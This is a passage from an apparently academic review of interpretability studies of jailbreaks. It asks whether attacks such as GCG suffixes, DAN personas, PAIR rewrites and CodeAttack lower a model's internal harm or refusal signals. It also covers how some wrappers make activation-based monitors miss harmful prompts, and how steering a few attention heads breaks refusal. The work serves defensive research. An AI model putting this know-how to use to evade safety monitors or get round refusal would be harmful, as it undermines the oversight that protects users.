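Luo and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the two cases apart. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and scored each one plain and wrapped. Write $\mu_{hw}$ for the average score, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $w$ is 1 for wrapped prompts and 0 for plain ones. The interaction is the wrapper's effect on harmful requests minus its effect on harmless ones:

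$$\tau_{HW} = (\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})-(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})$$

The change in contrast between harmful and harmless scores is 0 in the invented common-shift example and −3 in the invented lost-contrast example. On Llama-3.1-8B, Luo and colleagues measured a change of −0.257 (95% interval −0.359 to −0.158). Together with the other effects they report, this implies that wrapping lowered the average harmful score by about 0.22 and raised the average harmless score by about 0.03, so the contrast shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39.

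These wrappers reduced the contrast, but about 60% of it remained. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests also fell, from 0.936 to 0.803. A uniform shift in the scores would not have lowered it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the wrapped prompts, which such a shift leaves unchanged. The result is for one attention-based score, so it doesn't show that a harm direction in the residual stream would lose as much.

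The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* made the opposite error, flagging harmless requests because the template pushed their scores over its threshold. A wrapper can therefore make a monitor miss harmful prompts by lowering their scores, or raise false alarms by increasing the scores of harmless ones.

### Projection and cosine

A harm reading can also appear to fall because of how researchers measure it. For example, suppose an invented activation is (4, 3) and the harm direction is (1, 0). The projection is 4, the activation's length is 5, and the cosine is 0.8. A wrapper then adds a persona and a scenario, which change the activation only perpendicular to the harm direction, to (4, 9.17). The projection is still 4, but the length is now about 10, so the cosine has halved to 0.4.

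If a wrapper adds a large component perpendicular to the harm direction, a study that reports only cosines would find a large drop in harm, even though the component along the harm direction hasn't changed. This could affect the results of Ball and colleagues, who measure harm by cosine. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between two cosines, which is a little safer because their detector relies on the sign of that difference. Adding something perpendicular to both of their group averages shrinks the difference towards zero but doesn't change its sign.

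A fall in cosine may affect the model's later computation even when the projection stays the same. In Llama and similar models, each module rescales an activation to a standard size before using it. If the rest of the activation doubles in length, the harm component reaches the next module at about half its former strength. Because the projection is not always the right measure, it is sensible to report the cosine and the activation's length as well.

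The same split works for contrasts. The score $\rho$, which Chowdhury and colleagues use to compare the wrapped contrast $\delta$ with the plain contrast $r$, is the product of a ratio of lengths and a cosine:

$$\rho(\delta\mid r)=\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|r\|}\cdot\cos(\delta,r)$$

A low $\rho$ can mean either that harmful and harmless prompts have moved closer together or that they still differ as much but in another direction. In the second case, a monitor with a fixed direction fails, while a newly fitted one might succeed.

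### When both prompts are about to be answered

Several studies found that, at the last prompt token, the activations of jailbreaks resemble those of harmless prompts and have a low projection or cosine on the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues argue that this token mainly carries information about refusal, so the resemblance may arise only because the model is about to answer both prompts. It therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the jailbreak request as harmless.

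The objection also affects the comparison with plain harmful prompts. By definition, the model refuses the plain version and answers the successful jailbreak, so any direction that partly represents refusal should give the jailbreak a lower score. This could affect Ball and colleagues' results because they measured at a template token after the user's text. They knew of the problem and repeated their analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens.

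Even a drop in the contrast is ambiguous at the last prompt token, because the contrast there can reflect refusal as well as harm. In the invented example, the plain contrast of 4 is between a prompt the model refuses and one it answers, while the wrapped contrast of 1 is between two prompts it answers. If refusal accounted for 3 of the original 4 units, the part due to harm was 1 unit in both cases.

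Comparing prompts that the model treats alike partly separates harmfulness from refusal. If the model answers both a harmful and a harmless request in the same wrapper, any remaining difference between them can't come from one being refused. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which harmful and harmless prompts were still separable in deeper layers when the model answered both. They also cite a test in which the model refused both kinds of prompt, where the difference between them at the last prompt token gave a direction that was not effective at causing refusal. This fits their view that much of the usual direction's effect at this token comes from the contrast between refusing and answering.

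Measuring at the last instruction token reduces the confound but probably doesn't remove it. When Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens, Llama 3 still refused most plain harmful prompts, so much of the refusal can form without them.

### Selecting on success

Successful jailbreaks aren't a random sample of jailbreak attempts. A model may comply more readily with requests that it represents as only weakly harmful even without the jailbreak wrapper. If so, the successful jailbreaks would have low harm scores even if the wrapper had no effect on those scores, and comparing them with all plain harmful prompts would exaggerate the effect of the attack.

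Luo and colleagues' data suggest that low scores go with harmful answers even when the prompt has no jailbreak wrapper. Llama gave harmful answers to only five of the 100 plain requests, and these mostly scored below the rest. A randomly chosen one of the five had about a 13% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen one of the other 95. Five prompts are very few, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, 26%, is well below the 50% expected by chance.

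One remedy is to compare each successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request. Luo and colleagues did this for the 95 requests that Llama refused in plain form, 23 of which got harmful answers after wrapping. These 23 again scored low once wrapped. Their low scores distinguished them from the failed attempts much better than the change in score did. Ranking the requests by that change gave an AUROC of 0.421 for success, not far from chance.

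Selection explains only part of this. A lower wrapped score still predicted success after controlling for the plain score, the plain outcome and the wrapper family, so it held some information about success that the plain version didn't.

### Requests that have become milder

When an attack rewords the request, a lower harm score may be correct. For instance, persuasive rewriting may turn a demand for instructions for committing a crime into a question about how investigators study that crime.

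Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewrites had negative harm scores at the last instruction token, which means they were closer to the harmless average. Their results with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, suggest that the rewrites had become milder, or at least looked milder. For each of the three attacked models, Llama Guard flagged as harmful at most 17.8% of the successful persuasive prompts, compared with at least 97.8% of the successful prompts with optimised suffixes, which leave the wording of the request unchanged. Llama Guard can be fooled too, so this doesn't prove that the texts were milder, but it does mean that the low harm scores aren't unique to the attacked model.

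The way researchers count successful jailbreaks makes this worse. Zhao and colleagues identify refusals by matching refusal phrases, so a softened request that gets a harmless answer counts as a successful jailbreak with a low harm score. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether the answer gives the help that the original request asked for. People who haven't seen the original should also rate how harmful the rewritten prompt is. If its rating is as high as the original's and the model's harm score has still fallen, the attack has probably changed how the model interprets the request.

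### The design that would answer the question best

The best design starts with pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that match in topic, wording and requested output. Independent reviewers check the pairs. The model then receives each request on its own and inside several wrappers that keep its wording, with the same system message throughout. Attacks that rewrite the request need a separate test, with ratings of the rewritten text.

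The researchers fit the harm direction on separate requests and fix the layer and threshold before they look at any jailbreak. They then run every prompt and judge the answers by content. The main analysis covers requests that the model refuses in plain form but answers harmfully inside a jailbreak wrapper. It compares each wrapped request with its plain version and with a matched harmless request, both plain and wrapped. The researchers also report results for all attempts, to show how much the findings depend on selecting the successes. They compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones only within the same wrapper, and only where there are enough failures.

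Tokens can't attend to later text, so wrapper text placed after a request can't change the harm signal at the request itself, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore need to measure projections, cosines and lengths at the request, the last instruction token and the last prompt token. They should also fit a new direction on some of the wrapped prompts and test it on others. If the old direction fails and the new one works, harm is still readable, but along a different direction.

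If the model answers both wrapped harmful prompts and their harmless partners, and the gap between them along the harm direction is as large as it is for plain prompts, the signal has survived the attack at that layer and token. If the gap closes and no new direction recovers it, that is good evidence that the signal was lost there. Neither result would show why the model answered. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call their study correlational. To test the cause, researchers would have to restore the lost signal in a wrapped prompt, without adding refusal directly, and see whether the model refuses again. They would also have to make the same change to the harmless partner, to check that the edit doesn't make the model refuse everything.

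## Studies that find the harm signal lowered

The main evidence that jailbreaks weaken the harm signal comes from Ball and colleagues. Their 2024 preprint covered four models vulnerable to many attacks: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The version published in 2026 added three Llama models with stronger safety training (3 to 13 billion parameters) and a 26th type of jailbreak. The attacks include persona templates, rules that forbid the usual refusal words, demands for an odd writing style, harmful requests placed in lists of unrelated tasks, and optimised suffixes. Most of these rarely worked on the Llama models. The 26th type, which combines a hypothetical scenario with rules against refusing and an optimised suffix, succeeded on 78% to 95% of the 352 requests, depending on the model.

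### The fall at the end of the instruction

Ball and colleagues took their harm direction from activations at the template tag that closes the instruction, at a middle layer (layer 16 in the 7B models, layer 20 in the 13B and 14B models). For successful jailbreaks, they then computed the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at each token, from 20 tokens before the end of the instruction to 20 after it.

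On Vicuna 13B, the cosine similarity with the harm direction rises steeply for plain harmful prompts as the instruction ends, then tends to drop during the answer. At the end of the instruction, it is lower for every type of jailbreak than for plain prompts. The other models show a similar pattern, though the fall is much smaller on MPT 7B.

Because jailbreaks are compared with plain harmful prompts, their lower scores could reflect a weaker refusal signal as well as a weaker harm signal. Ball and colleagues tested their direction by adding it to harmless questions, which the models then refused, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. When they used a direction averaged over all tokens, jailbreaks still scored lower than plain prompts, but the difference was smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This would be expected if refusal accounted for part of the original difference.

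Selection may also exaggerate the drop in the harm signal, because the baseline averages over all the plain harmful questions, while the jailbreak averages include only requests where the attack worked.

The attacks that lowered the harm signal most were not the most successful, though one might expect them to be if lowering the signal were what makes a jailbreak work. The two largest falls came from a list of unrelated tasks and a set of poetry and prose assignments. The poetry and prose assignments succeeded on only 32.7% of requests with Vicuna 13B and 30.1% with Qwen. An evil-persona template lowered the cosine much less on Qwen, yet it succeeded on 96.0% of requests.

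Ball and colleagues offer two explanations for why some attacks work without lowering the harm signal much. Safety training may not have taught the model to refuse requests in that form, even if the model recognises the harm. Or its tendency to follow instructions may outweigh its tendency to refuse.

The large falls may simply reflect that most of the prompt, including its end, is harmless. Both of those attacks surround the harmful request with harmless writing tasks and finish on a harmless one, such as a recipe. A low harm reading at the end of the instruction could therefore be a fair description of the whole prompt. Ball and colleagues had no harmless requests in the same format to check this against.

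Across attack types, the average fall in the harm signal doesn't match the success rate, but the two could still be linked within a type. The prompts with the weakest harm signal might be the ones that succeed. Ball and colleagues measured the fall only on successful attacks, so their data can't show whether this happens.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball and colleagues also looked for something that different jailbreaks have in common. For each type, they took the activation for a request with the jailbreak, again at the closing tag, subtracted the activation for the same request without it, and averaged the differences over 282 requests. The resulting jailbreak vector describes how that type of attack moves the activations.

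The vectors for different attacks point in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four original models. To check whether any two vectors would be this similar, Ball and colleagues made one from requests translated into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and another from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, though the gap was smaller on MPT. In every original model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors also pointed partly away from the harm direction.

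They then tested whether subtracting one attack's vector would stop other attacks. For each type of jailbreak, they took 20 successful examples that they hadn't used to build its vector and subtracted a vector at every token in the middle layer. The vector from GCG suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test on both Vicuna models and Qwen, including the personas and style rules. Even the least effective vector on any of the seven models left only 17.8% of the jailbreaks working. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made models answer them much more often than adding a random vector did.

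Subtracting a vector can stop jailbreaks even when most of the attempts used to build it failed. The poetry attack succeeded on 115 of the 352 requests with Vicuna 13B, so at least 167 of the 282 pairs behind its vector must have been failed attempts. Yet after that vector was subtracted, only 1.2% of the previously successful jailbreaks still worked. The vector must therefore capture an effect the wrapper has even when the model refuses, and that effect can't by itself explain why some attempts succeed.

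Ball and colleagues tested how much of the effect depends on the harm direction by removing that direction from each jailbreak vector, leaving a residual vector. If jailbreaks work mainly by lowering the harm signal, subtracting the residual vector should stop far fewer of them than subtracting the full vector. The table shows the average share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each subtraction.

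| Model | Jailbreak vector | Residual vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(The paper gives the last two models the same residual figure to two decimal places, with the same standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

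In six models, removing the harm direction made the vectors much less effective, although they still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector. In MPT, removing it made almost no difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harm signal is a central mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one.

The experiment is better evidence about what causes refusal than about whether jailbreaks lower the harm signal. Most jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harm direction, so subtracting one adds some of that direction to the activations. Adding the harm direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, so it should stop jailbreaks whether or not they had lowered the harm signal. Removing the harm direction from the jailbreak vector would then weaken the effect, as the table shows. Removing it reduced the similarity between the jailbreak vectors only slightly,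 so most of what the attacks have in common lies outside the harm direction.

Some of the effect may also come from damage to the models. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for the Llama models and 2.8 for Vicuna and MPT. Still, damage can't account for most of the results, since the models usually refused outright after the subtraction.

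### Probes at every layer

Ball and colleagues relied mainly on one layer per model. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) follows the signal through all the layers of five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) is a later version of the same study.

They trained probes on harmful prompts from AdvBench and on harmless versions that GPT-4 wrote by changing the request, for instance from stealing personal information to protecting it. All readings came from the last token of the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, probes at around layer 10 and later distinguished the plain harmful prompts from the harmless ones with about 99% accuracy.

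He and colleagues then gave the probes prompts from seven attacks, including GCG and PAIR. Of the other five, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz start from human-written prompts and alter them automatically over many rounds. DeepInception puts the request inside several layers of fiction, ReNeLLM rewrites it and sets it in a task such as filling in a table, and CodeChameleon turns it into a programming task.

In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classed most of the jailbreaks as safe. On Llama-2-7B, they classed prompts from DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon as safe at every layer, but classed AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful in the final layers. He and colleagues conclude that all these jailbreaks initially make the model represent harmful prompts as safe, and that later layers correct this for some of them.

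The early layers are weak evidence for this, because the probes on Llama-2-7B reach their full accuracy only from about layer 10 and before that can't reliably separate even plain prompts. The later result has a different problem, which is that the probes were trained only on plain prompts and the study had no harmless requests in the format of the attacks. The three attacks that the probes classed as safe throughout also change the form of the prompt a great deal. A probe might class any story or programming task as safe because it looks unlike a short harmful command. That would be a shift common to harmful and harmless prompts, rather than a loss of the contrast between them.

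Refusal also makes the results from the later layers harder to interpret. To see what their probes had learned, He and colleagues converted the probes' directions into words, using the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. For two of the three types of probe, one end of the direction gave words such as "Sure" and the other gave words such as "cannot" and "Sorry". He and colleagues take this as confirmation that the directions represent safety. But models use these words to begin complying or refusing, so the probes may be predicting how the answer will begin.

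The answers to some successful jailbreaks support this reading. In *JailbreakLens*, He and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks that the model answers directly from those that it first refuses, with an apology, and then answers anyway. The probes gave the second kind lower safety scores than other jailbreaks with a similar effect on the parts of the model that control refusal. In one AutoDAN example, the answer opens with a refusal and later turns to the harmful task. When the researchers decoded a PAIR prompt layer by layer, they found refusal words through the last layer and no words of agreement.

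The final layers class AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful, perhaps partly because the model is about to apologise. These cases also show that a jailbreak can succeed even when the activation before the answer still points to a refusal.

He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, that push the model most strongly towards refusing or complying. Across the five models, the more a jailbreak shifted these heads towards compliance, the safer the probes rated it, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This correlation ties the probe reading to refusal more than to harm, and it comes partly from the method. They scored each head by how far it pushed towards a complying word and away from a refusing one, and they chose those two words by decoding the probe's own direction.

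In Llama-2-7B, the attacks affected the refusal head differently. Relative to a score of 1 on plain harmful prompts, its score fell to 0.10 for DeepInception but stayed at 0.9997 for both GCG and PAIR. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that every attack suppresses the refusal signal. GCG and PAIR instead raised the score of the head that pushes towards compliance from about zero to 0.98, almost its level on harmless prompts. These two attacks seem to work on this model by adding a push to comply, without weakening a signal that normally accompanies harmful requests.

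In *JailbreakScope*, He and colleagues acknowledge, as Llorente-Saguer does, that accurate probes don't show what a model uses when it refuses.

### Telling successful attempts from failed ones

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones rather than with plain prompts, on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its probes use the final token of the prompt to predict whether the attempt will succeed. Half of the attempts in each model's data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

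When the test included the same kinds of attack as the training data, the main probes were right more than 80% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and type of probe, but was between 74% and 79% on Ministral, which had no special safety training.

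The paper concludes that different attacks exploit different features of the model, but the drop could also have two other explanations. First, success rates varied greatly between attacks. On Ministral, for example, one persona template succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median attack 26%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar attacks just by identifying the attack, which would not help on a new one. Second, a shift common to the new attack's prompts would lower a probe's accuracy on them but not its AUROC.

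These results don't necessarily contradict Ball and colleagues' finding that one attack's vector stops the others, because the two experiments test different things. A push towards refusal may stop every kind of jailbreak, whatever made each one work, even if the same direction doesn't predict which attempts succeed. The probing paper also acknowledges that there may be universal features its probes were unable to find.

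The researchers also altered the models' activations until a probe would predict success or failure, and measured how often the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests. With a small neural network as the probe, average compliance rose from 21.0% to 41.0% when they altered activations towards success and fell to 4.8% when they altered them towards failure. With a linear probe, the figures were 27.8% and 15.2%. The features that predict success thus have some influence on whether a model complies. They may not be features of harm, because every prompt in the training data contained a harmful request, so the probes never had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

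Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, make a tighter comparison by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the system message, using short personality descriptions unrelated to safety. None of these made any of the seven models answer plain harmful requests, but some had a large effect on jailbreaks. In the most extreme case, a description raised an attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%.

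One study attacked Llama-2-13B with a written template combined with an optimised suffix. It ran 50 harmful requests with the usual setup and with each of five personality descriptions. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests in the usual setup and on between 6% and 38% with the descriptions, for a total of 56 successes in 300 attempts. A linear probe on the model's activations at the final input token predicted which attempts had succeeded, with an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976 across layers.

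That is a very good result for attempts that all use the same attack, so the probe can't have been relying on the type of wrapper. But each of the 50 requests appears six times, once per setup. If copies of the same request were in both the training and test data, the probe could have learned which requests Llama tends to answer.

Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between a setup's average score on the probe's direction and its success rate. This is limited additional evidence, because the correlation is based on six data points and largely follows from the first result. If the probe scores successful attempts higher than failed ones, a setup with more successes will usually have a higher average.

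A harder test used 15 ordinary role descriptions that people had shared online, such as a mathematics teacher or a translator. The probe trained on the personality descriptions still reached an AUROC of 0.890, but the correlation between average score and success rate fell to 0.61. So what the probe had learned carried over only partly to new system messages.

Park and colleagues describe their direction as related to refusal and don't claim that it causes the outcome. They are right not to call it a harm direction, because all 300 attempts carried harmful requests. The probe also read the token just before the answer, where it may predict success by detecting little more than the model's decision to answer or refuse. The result leaves open whether Llama-2-13B represented the requests as less harmful in the successful attempts or as equally harmful in all of them.

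### Where different jailbreaks lie

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for individual prompts from seven families of jailbreak and four sets of harmless prompts. The jailbreak families lie in different regions. Some overlap with harmless prompts, including the alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, and others are further away. Jailbreaks therefore may not all work by moving prompts into the region of harmless ones.

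Ball and colleagues had seen something similar in their preprint. They plotted how adding each jailbreak to a plain request changed the activation at the closing tag. Prompts with the same type of jailbreak clustered together, even for GCG, which gives every request a different suffix. On the Vicuna models, attacks based on related ideas also lay near each other, with rules about style in one group and evil personas in another.

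Both sets of plots use principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. A wrapper changes a prompt's length, style and topic, so these directions probably reflect format more than harm. Two groups that overlap in such a plot may be far apart along a direction it leaves out. Dang and colleagues note that their plots can't establish whether the jailbreak families share a safety direction. Still, the plots make it unlikely that every jailbreak moves prompts to the same place, so a monitor trained on one family could easily miss another.

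## Studies that measure harmfulness and refusal separately

Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues mostly take their readings at the end of each prompt, where a lower score can mean less harm, less refusal or both. Zhao and colleagues and Chua and colleagues measure harm at the last instruction token of every prompt and refusal at the last prompt token. Both studies found that attacks differ in how they change these two readings.

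### Two scores for each prompt

The harm score that Zhao and colleagues use is a prompt's cosine with the harmful average, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, minus its cosine with the harmless average, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. To analyse jailbreaks, they average it over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}}(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(\ell,\,\text{inst})}(x),\,\mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h^{(\ell,\,\text{inst})}(x),\,\mu^{(\ell)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

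The refusal score, $\Delta_{\text{refuse}}$, uses the same formula at the last prompt token, with the averages for refused and accepted instructions. A positive value means the prompt is closer to the average for refused instructions.

They computed both scores for three kinds of successful jailbreak: GCG suffixes, persuasive rewrites and templates such as personas. The refusal scores were generally negative, as expected for prompts the model is about to answer. The harm scores varied more. Some prompts with suffixes or templates kept a high harm score, while some persuasive prompts had a negative one.

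Latent Guard flags a prompt whenever the harm score is positive, so its results indicate how common each case was. It flagged between 91% and 100% of the successful suffix prompts, depending on the model. For persuasive prompts, the figure was 41.6% on Llama-2-7B, 65.0% on Llama-3-8B and 75.0% on Qwen2-7B. So even persuasion usually left the harm score positive on two of the three models. (The monitor's harmful average came from a slightly different set of prompts, so these shares may not match the earlier analysis exactly.)

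All successful template jailbreaks had a positive harm score on the two Llama models, but only 53.5% did on Qwen2. The Qwen2 result is more surprising than the result for persuasion because a template leaves the harmful request intact, so the lower scores can't be due to a milder request. The template could still have lowered the score of any request placed in it, harmful or not.

The last instruction token also falls in a different kind of text for each attack. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, the template ends with the harmful request, the suffix prompt with gibberish, and the persuasive prompt with an assurance that its purpose is educational. Some of the difference between attacks may come from these endings.

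The shares above measure how often the harm signal stayed on the harmful side, not how much of it remained. If an attack lowers a prompt's score from 0.20 to 0.05, the prompt still counts as harmful because the score is positive, even though it has fallen by three quarters.

### Persona, PAIR and code prompts

Chua and colleagues extended this approach to other attacks when they introduced HARC, a training method that links the harm and refusal signals. They computed both directions from the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations, so the directions differ only in the token used to compute them. The refusal direction may therefore also partly represent harm, as in Arditi and colleagues' work.

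They then measured successful jailbreaks from DAN personas, PAIR rewrites and CodeAttack at layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. DAN prompts had a high harm reading and a low refusal reading. PAIR prompts had a raised refusal reading and a harm reading below that of ordinary harmless prompts. CodeAttack prompts were low on both and overlapped with harmless prompts.

Harm readings were high from layer 12 to layer 28 for plain harmful prompts and DAN prompts, near zero throughout for CodeAttack, and negative at nearly every layer for PAIR. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewriting makes harmful requests resemble educational or safety-conscious text, which the model represents as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts.

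But PAIR's most negative readings included those in the first few layers and the last few. The model has done little processing after only a few layers, so the negative reading there probably reflects wording or style more than a judgement about harm. The AdvBench prompts are short commands, and a carefully phrased question could score very low on a direction that partly separates commands from conversation. Testing harmless requests rewritten in the same way would show whether this happens, but the study compares the jailbreaks only with plain harmless prompts.

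The missing comparison also affects the results for the other two attacks. DAN's high harm reading might come from the persona text, since the detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* flagged most of the harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template. CodeAttack's low reading might come from the code format. To answer a request hidden in code, the model has to work out what the request is, so its activations must contain some information about it. That information may not lie along a harm direction computed from plain English prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions.

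They repeated the measurements on Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 24. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR had moderate to high readings on both directions. The finding that personas keep the harm signal and lose the refusal signal therefore holds clearly for only one of the two models. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they report that PAIR's harm reading is negative on both models, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result above.

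The Qwen result also weakens the paper's general claim that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. Only a successful jailbreak that leaves both signals strong could contradict this claim, and DAN and PAIR come close to that on Qwen.

### How the layer affects the result

On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 and falls between layers 20 and 28. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with the two directions entangled in early layers and separate in deeper ones. Where the directions are closely aligned, an activation that scores high on one tends to score high on the other, so it is hard to tell which signal an attack has changed.

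Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 because the two directions are far apart there. That makes the readings easier to separate, but layer 27 may not be the layer that matters most for refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched all layers of the same model for the direction that best controlled refusal and found it at layer 11, close to where Chua and colleagues' directions are most alike. By layer 27, the refusal reading may partly reflect the wording of the coming answer instead of the process that led to it.

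The choice of layer may also explain some of the disagreement with Ball and colleagues, who measured about halfway through their models. If those models resemble Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions may still overlap at that depth, and a loss of refusal could look like a loss of harm. This won't apply to models like Qwen-2.5-7B, where the cosine between the two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers, with no strong peak in the middle.

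Zhao and colleagues average their score over all layers so that they don't have to choose one. But the averaged score can't show whether an attack weakens the harm signal in early layers, late layers or all of them.

### Why PAIR might succeed with the refusal signal active

Chua and colleagues report that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B is a counterexample, because its prompts succeed even though they raise the refusal reading. Several explanations are possible, but the study tests none of them.

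The model may have both a refusal signal and a stronger signal to comply. He et al. found something like this in Llama-2-7B, where the PAIR attack left the main refusal head almost unchanged but strongly activated a head that promotes compliance. This explanation has the most direct support, although that support comes from a different model.

The attack may also interfere with refusal at a point that measurements at layer 27 don't capture. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B contributes to the refusal direction. They compared refused requests with successful attacks on the same requests. The attacks included PAIR, GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. Only 378 of about 10,000 attempts on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 met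 their criteria.

Some heads, mostly in the early layers, contributed less to refusal under attack, while others in the middle layers contributed more. Yin and colleagues then imitated the attacks by pushing eight of the early heads away from refusal on plain harmful prompts. This made 95.0% of the prompts succeed on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when they pushed about 20 randomly chosen heads. A change in a few early heads can therefore make refusal fail, even if other heads still support it.

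It is less clear whether the remaining activity represents harm. The middle-layer heads that grew stronger under attack responded mainly to the words of the attack, not to the harmful request, and the study included no harmless requests in the same format. The average size of the activity in the middle layers was also 44% lower on Llama 2 and 28% lower on Llama 3 than with plain harmful prompts. Yin and colleagues pooled the attacks, so their results can't show whether PAIR works this way.

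A third possibility is that many of the successful PAIR answers open with an apology, as some jailbroken answers did in He and colleagues' study. The refusal reading would then match the opening words but not the rest of the answer.

The refusal direction may also respond to something other than refusal. It comes from the difference between AdvBench and UltraChat prompts, so a request that discusses danger or safety in careful language might score high without making the model likely to refuse. Researchers could check this by removing the direction from the model's layer 27 activations on PAIR prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

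### The harm signal during the answer

A prompt can hide its purpose, but a harmful answer usually can't. To test whether the harm signal returns once the model starts writing, Chua and colleagues computed new directions from the answers. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: harmless answers to safe prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers. To get harmful answers to requests that the model normally refuses, they ablated the refusal direction while it wrote. They then subtracted the averages:

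$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}}\propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\qquad\qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{ref}}\propto \bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The refusal direction comes from comparing two ways of responding to harmful requests, so it should depend less on the prompt's topic than the harm direction does, which comes from comparing answers to different prompts. The harm direction may capture harm in the prompt or in the answer so far, since answer tokens can attend to both.

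At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both directions, near the answers to plain harmful prompts. CodeAttack answers differed from harmless ones but scored lower than the DAN and PAIR answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it didn't recognise the harm in the prompt. They found a similar pattern on Qwen-2.5-7B.

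DAN prompts already had a high harm reading on Llama, so the evidence that the harm signal returns comes mainly from PAIR. The signal may not return for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues describe the model's answers to CodeAttack prompts as distinct from harmless ones in their main analysis, but they later write that the model treats both the prompts and the answers as fully benign.

The main comparison uses the token where each group's reading peaks, because different attacks produce their strongest readings at different points in the answer. This also makes a signal easier to find. It can show that a harm signal appears somewhere in the first 32 tokens, but not that it is present throughout them.

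The two answer directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.27 at layer 27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Because both directions use the average harmful answer, a positive cosine has a specific meaning:

$$(\bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}})\cdot(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}})>0$$

It follows that refusals score higher on the harm direction, on average, than harmful answers do, so a high harm score could come partly from warnings or apologies in the answer. It also follows that harmful answers score higher on the refusal direction than harmless ones, even when the model isn't refusing.

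Chua and colleagues interpret the high refusal reading in DAN and PAIR answers as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. The overlap is a simpler explanation for at least part of that high reading. The harm result is stronger because the harm direction came from answers to plain requests and still separated answers to DAN and PAIR prompts from harmless answers.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives further evidence that a model can carry a readable harm signal without refusing. It studies an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. A harm monitor caught all the attacked harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. But when the researchers added the harm direction throughout the answer, the best settings made the model refuse 71% to 83% of harmful requests and 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

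### Separating the signals without relying on token position

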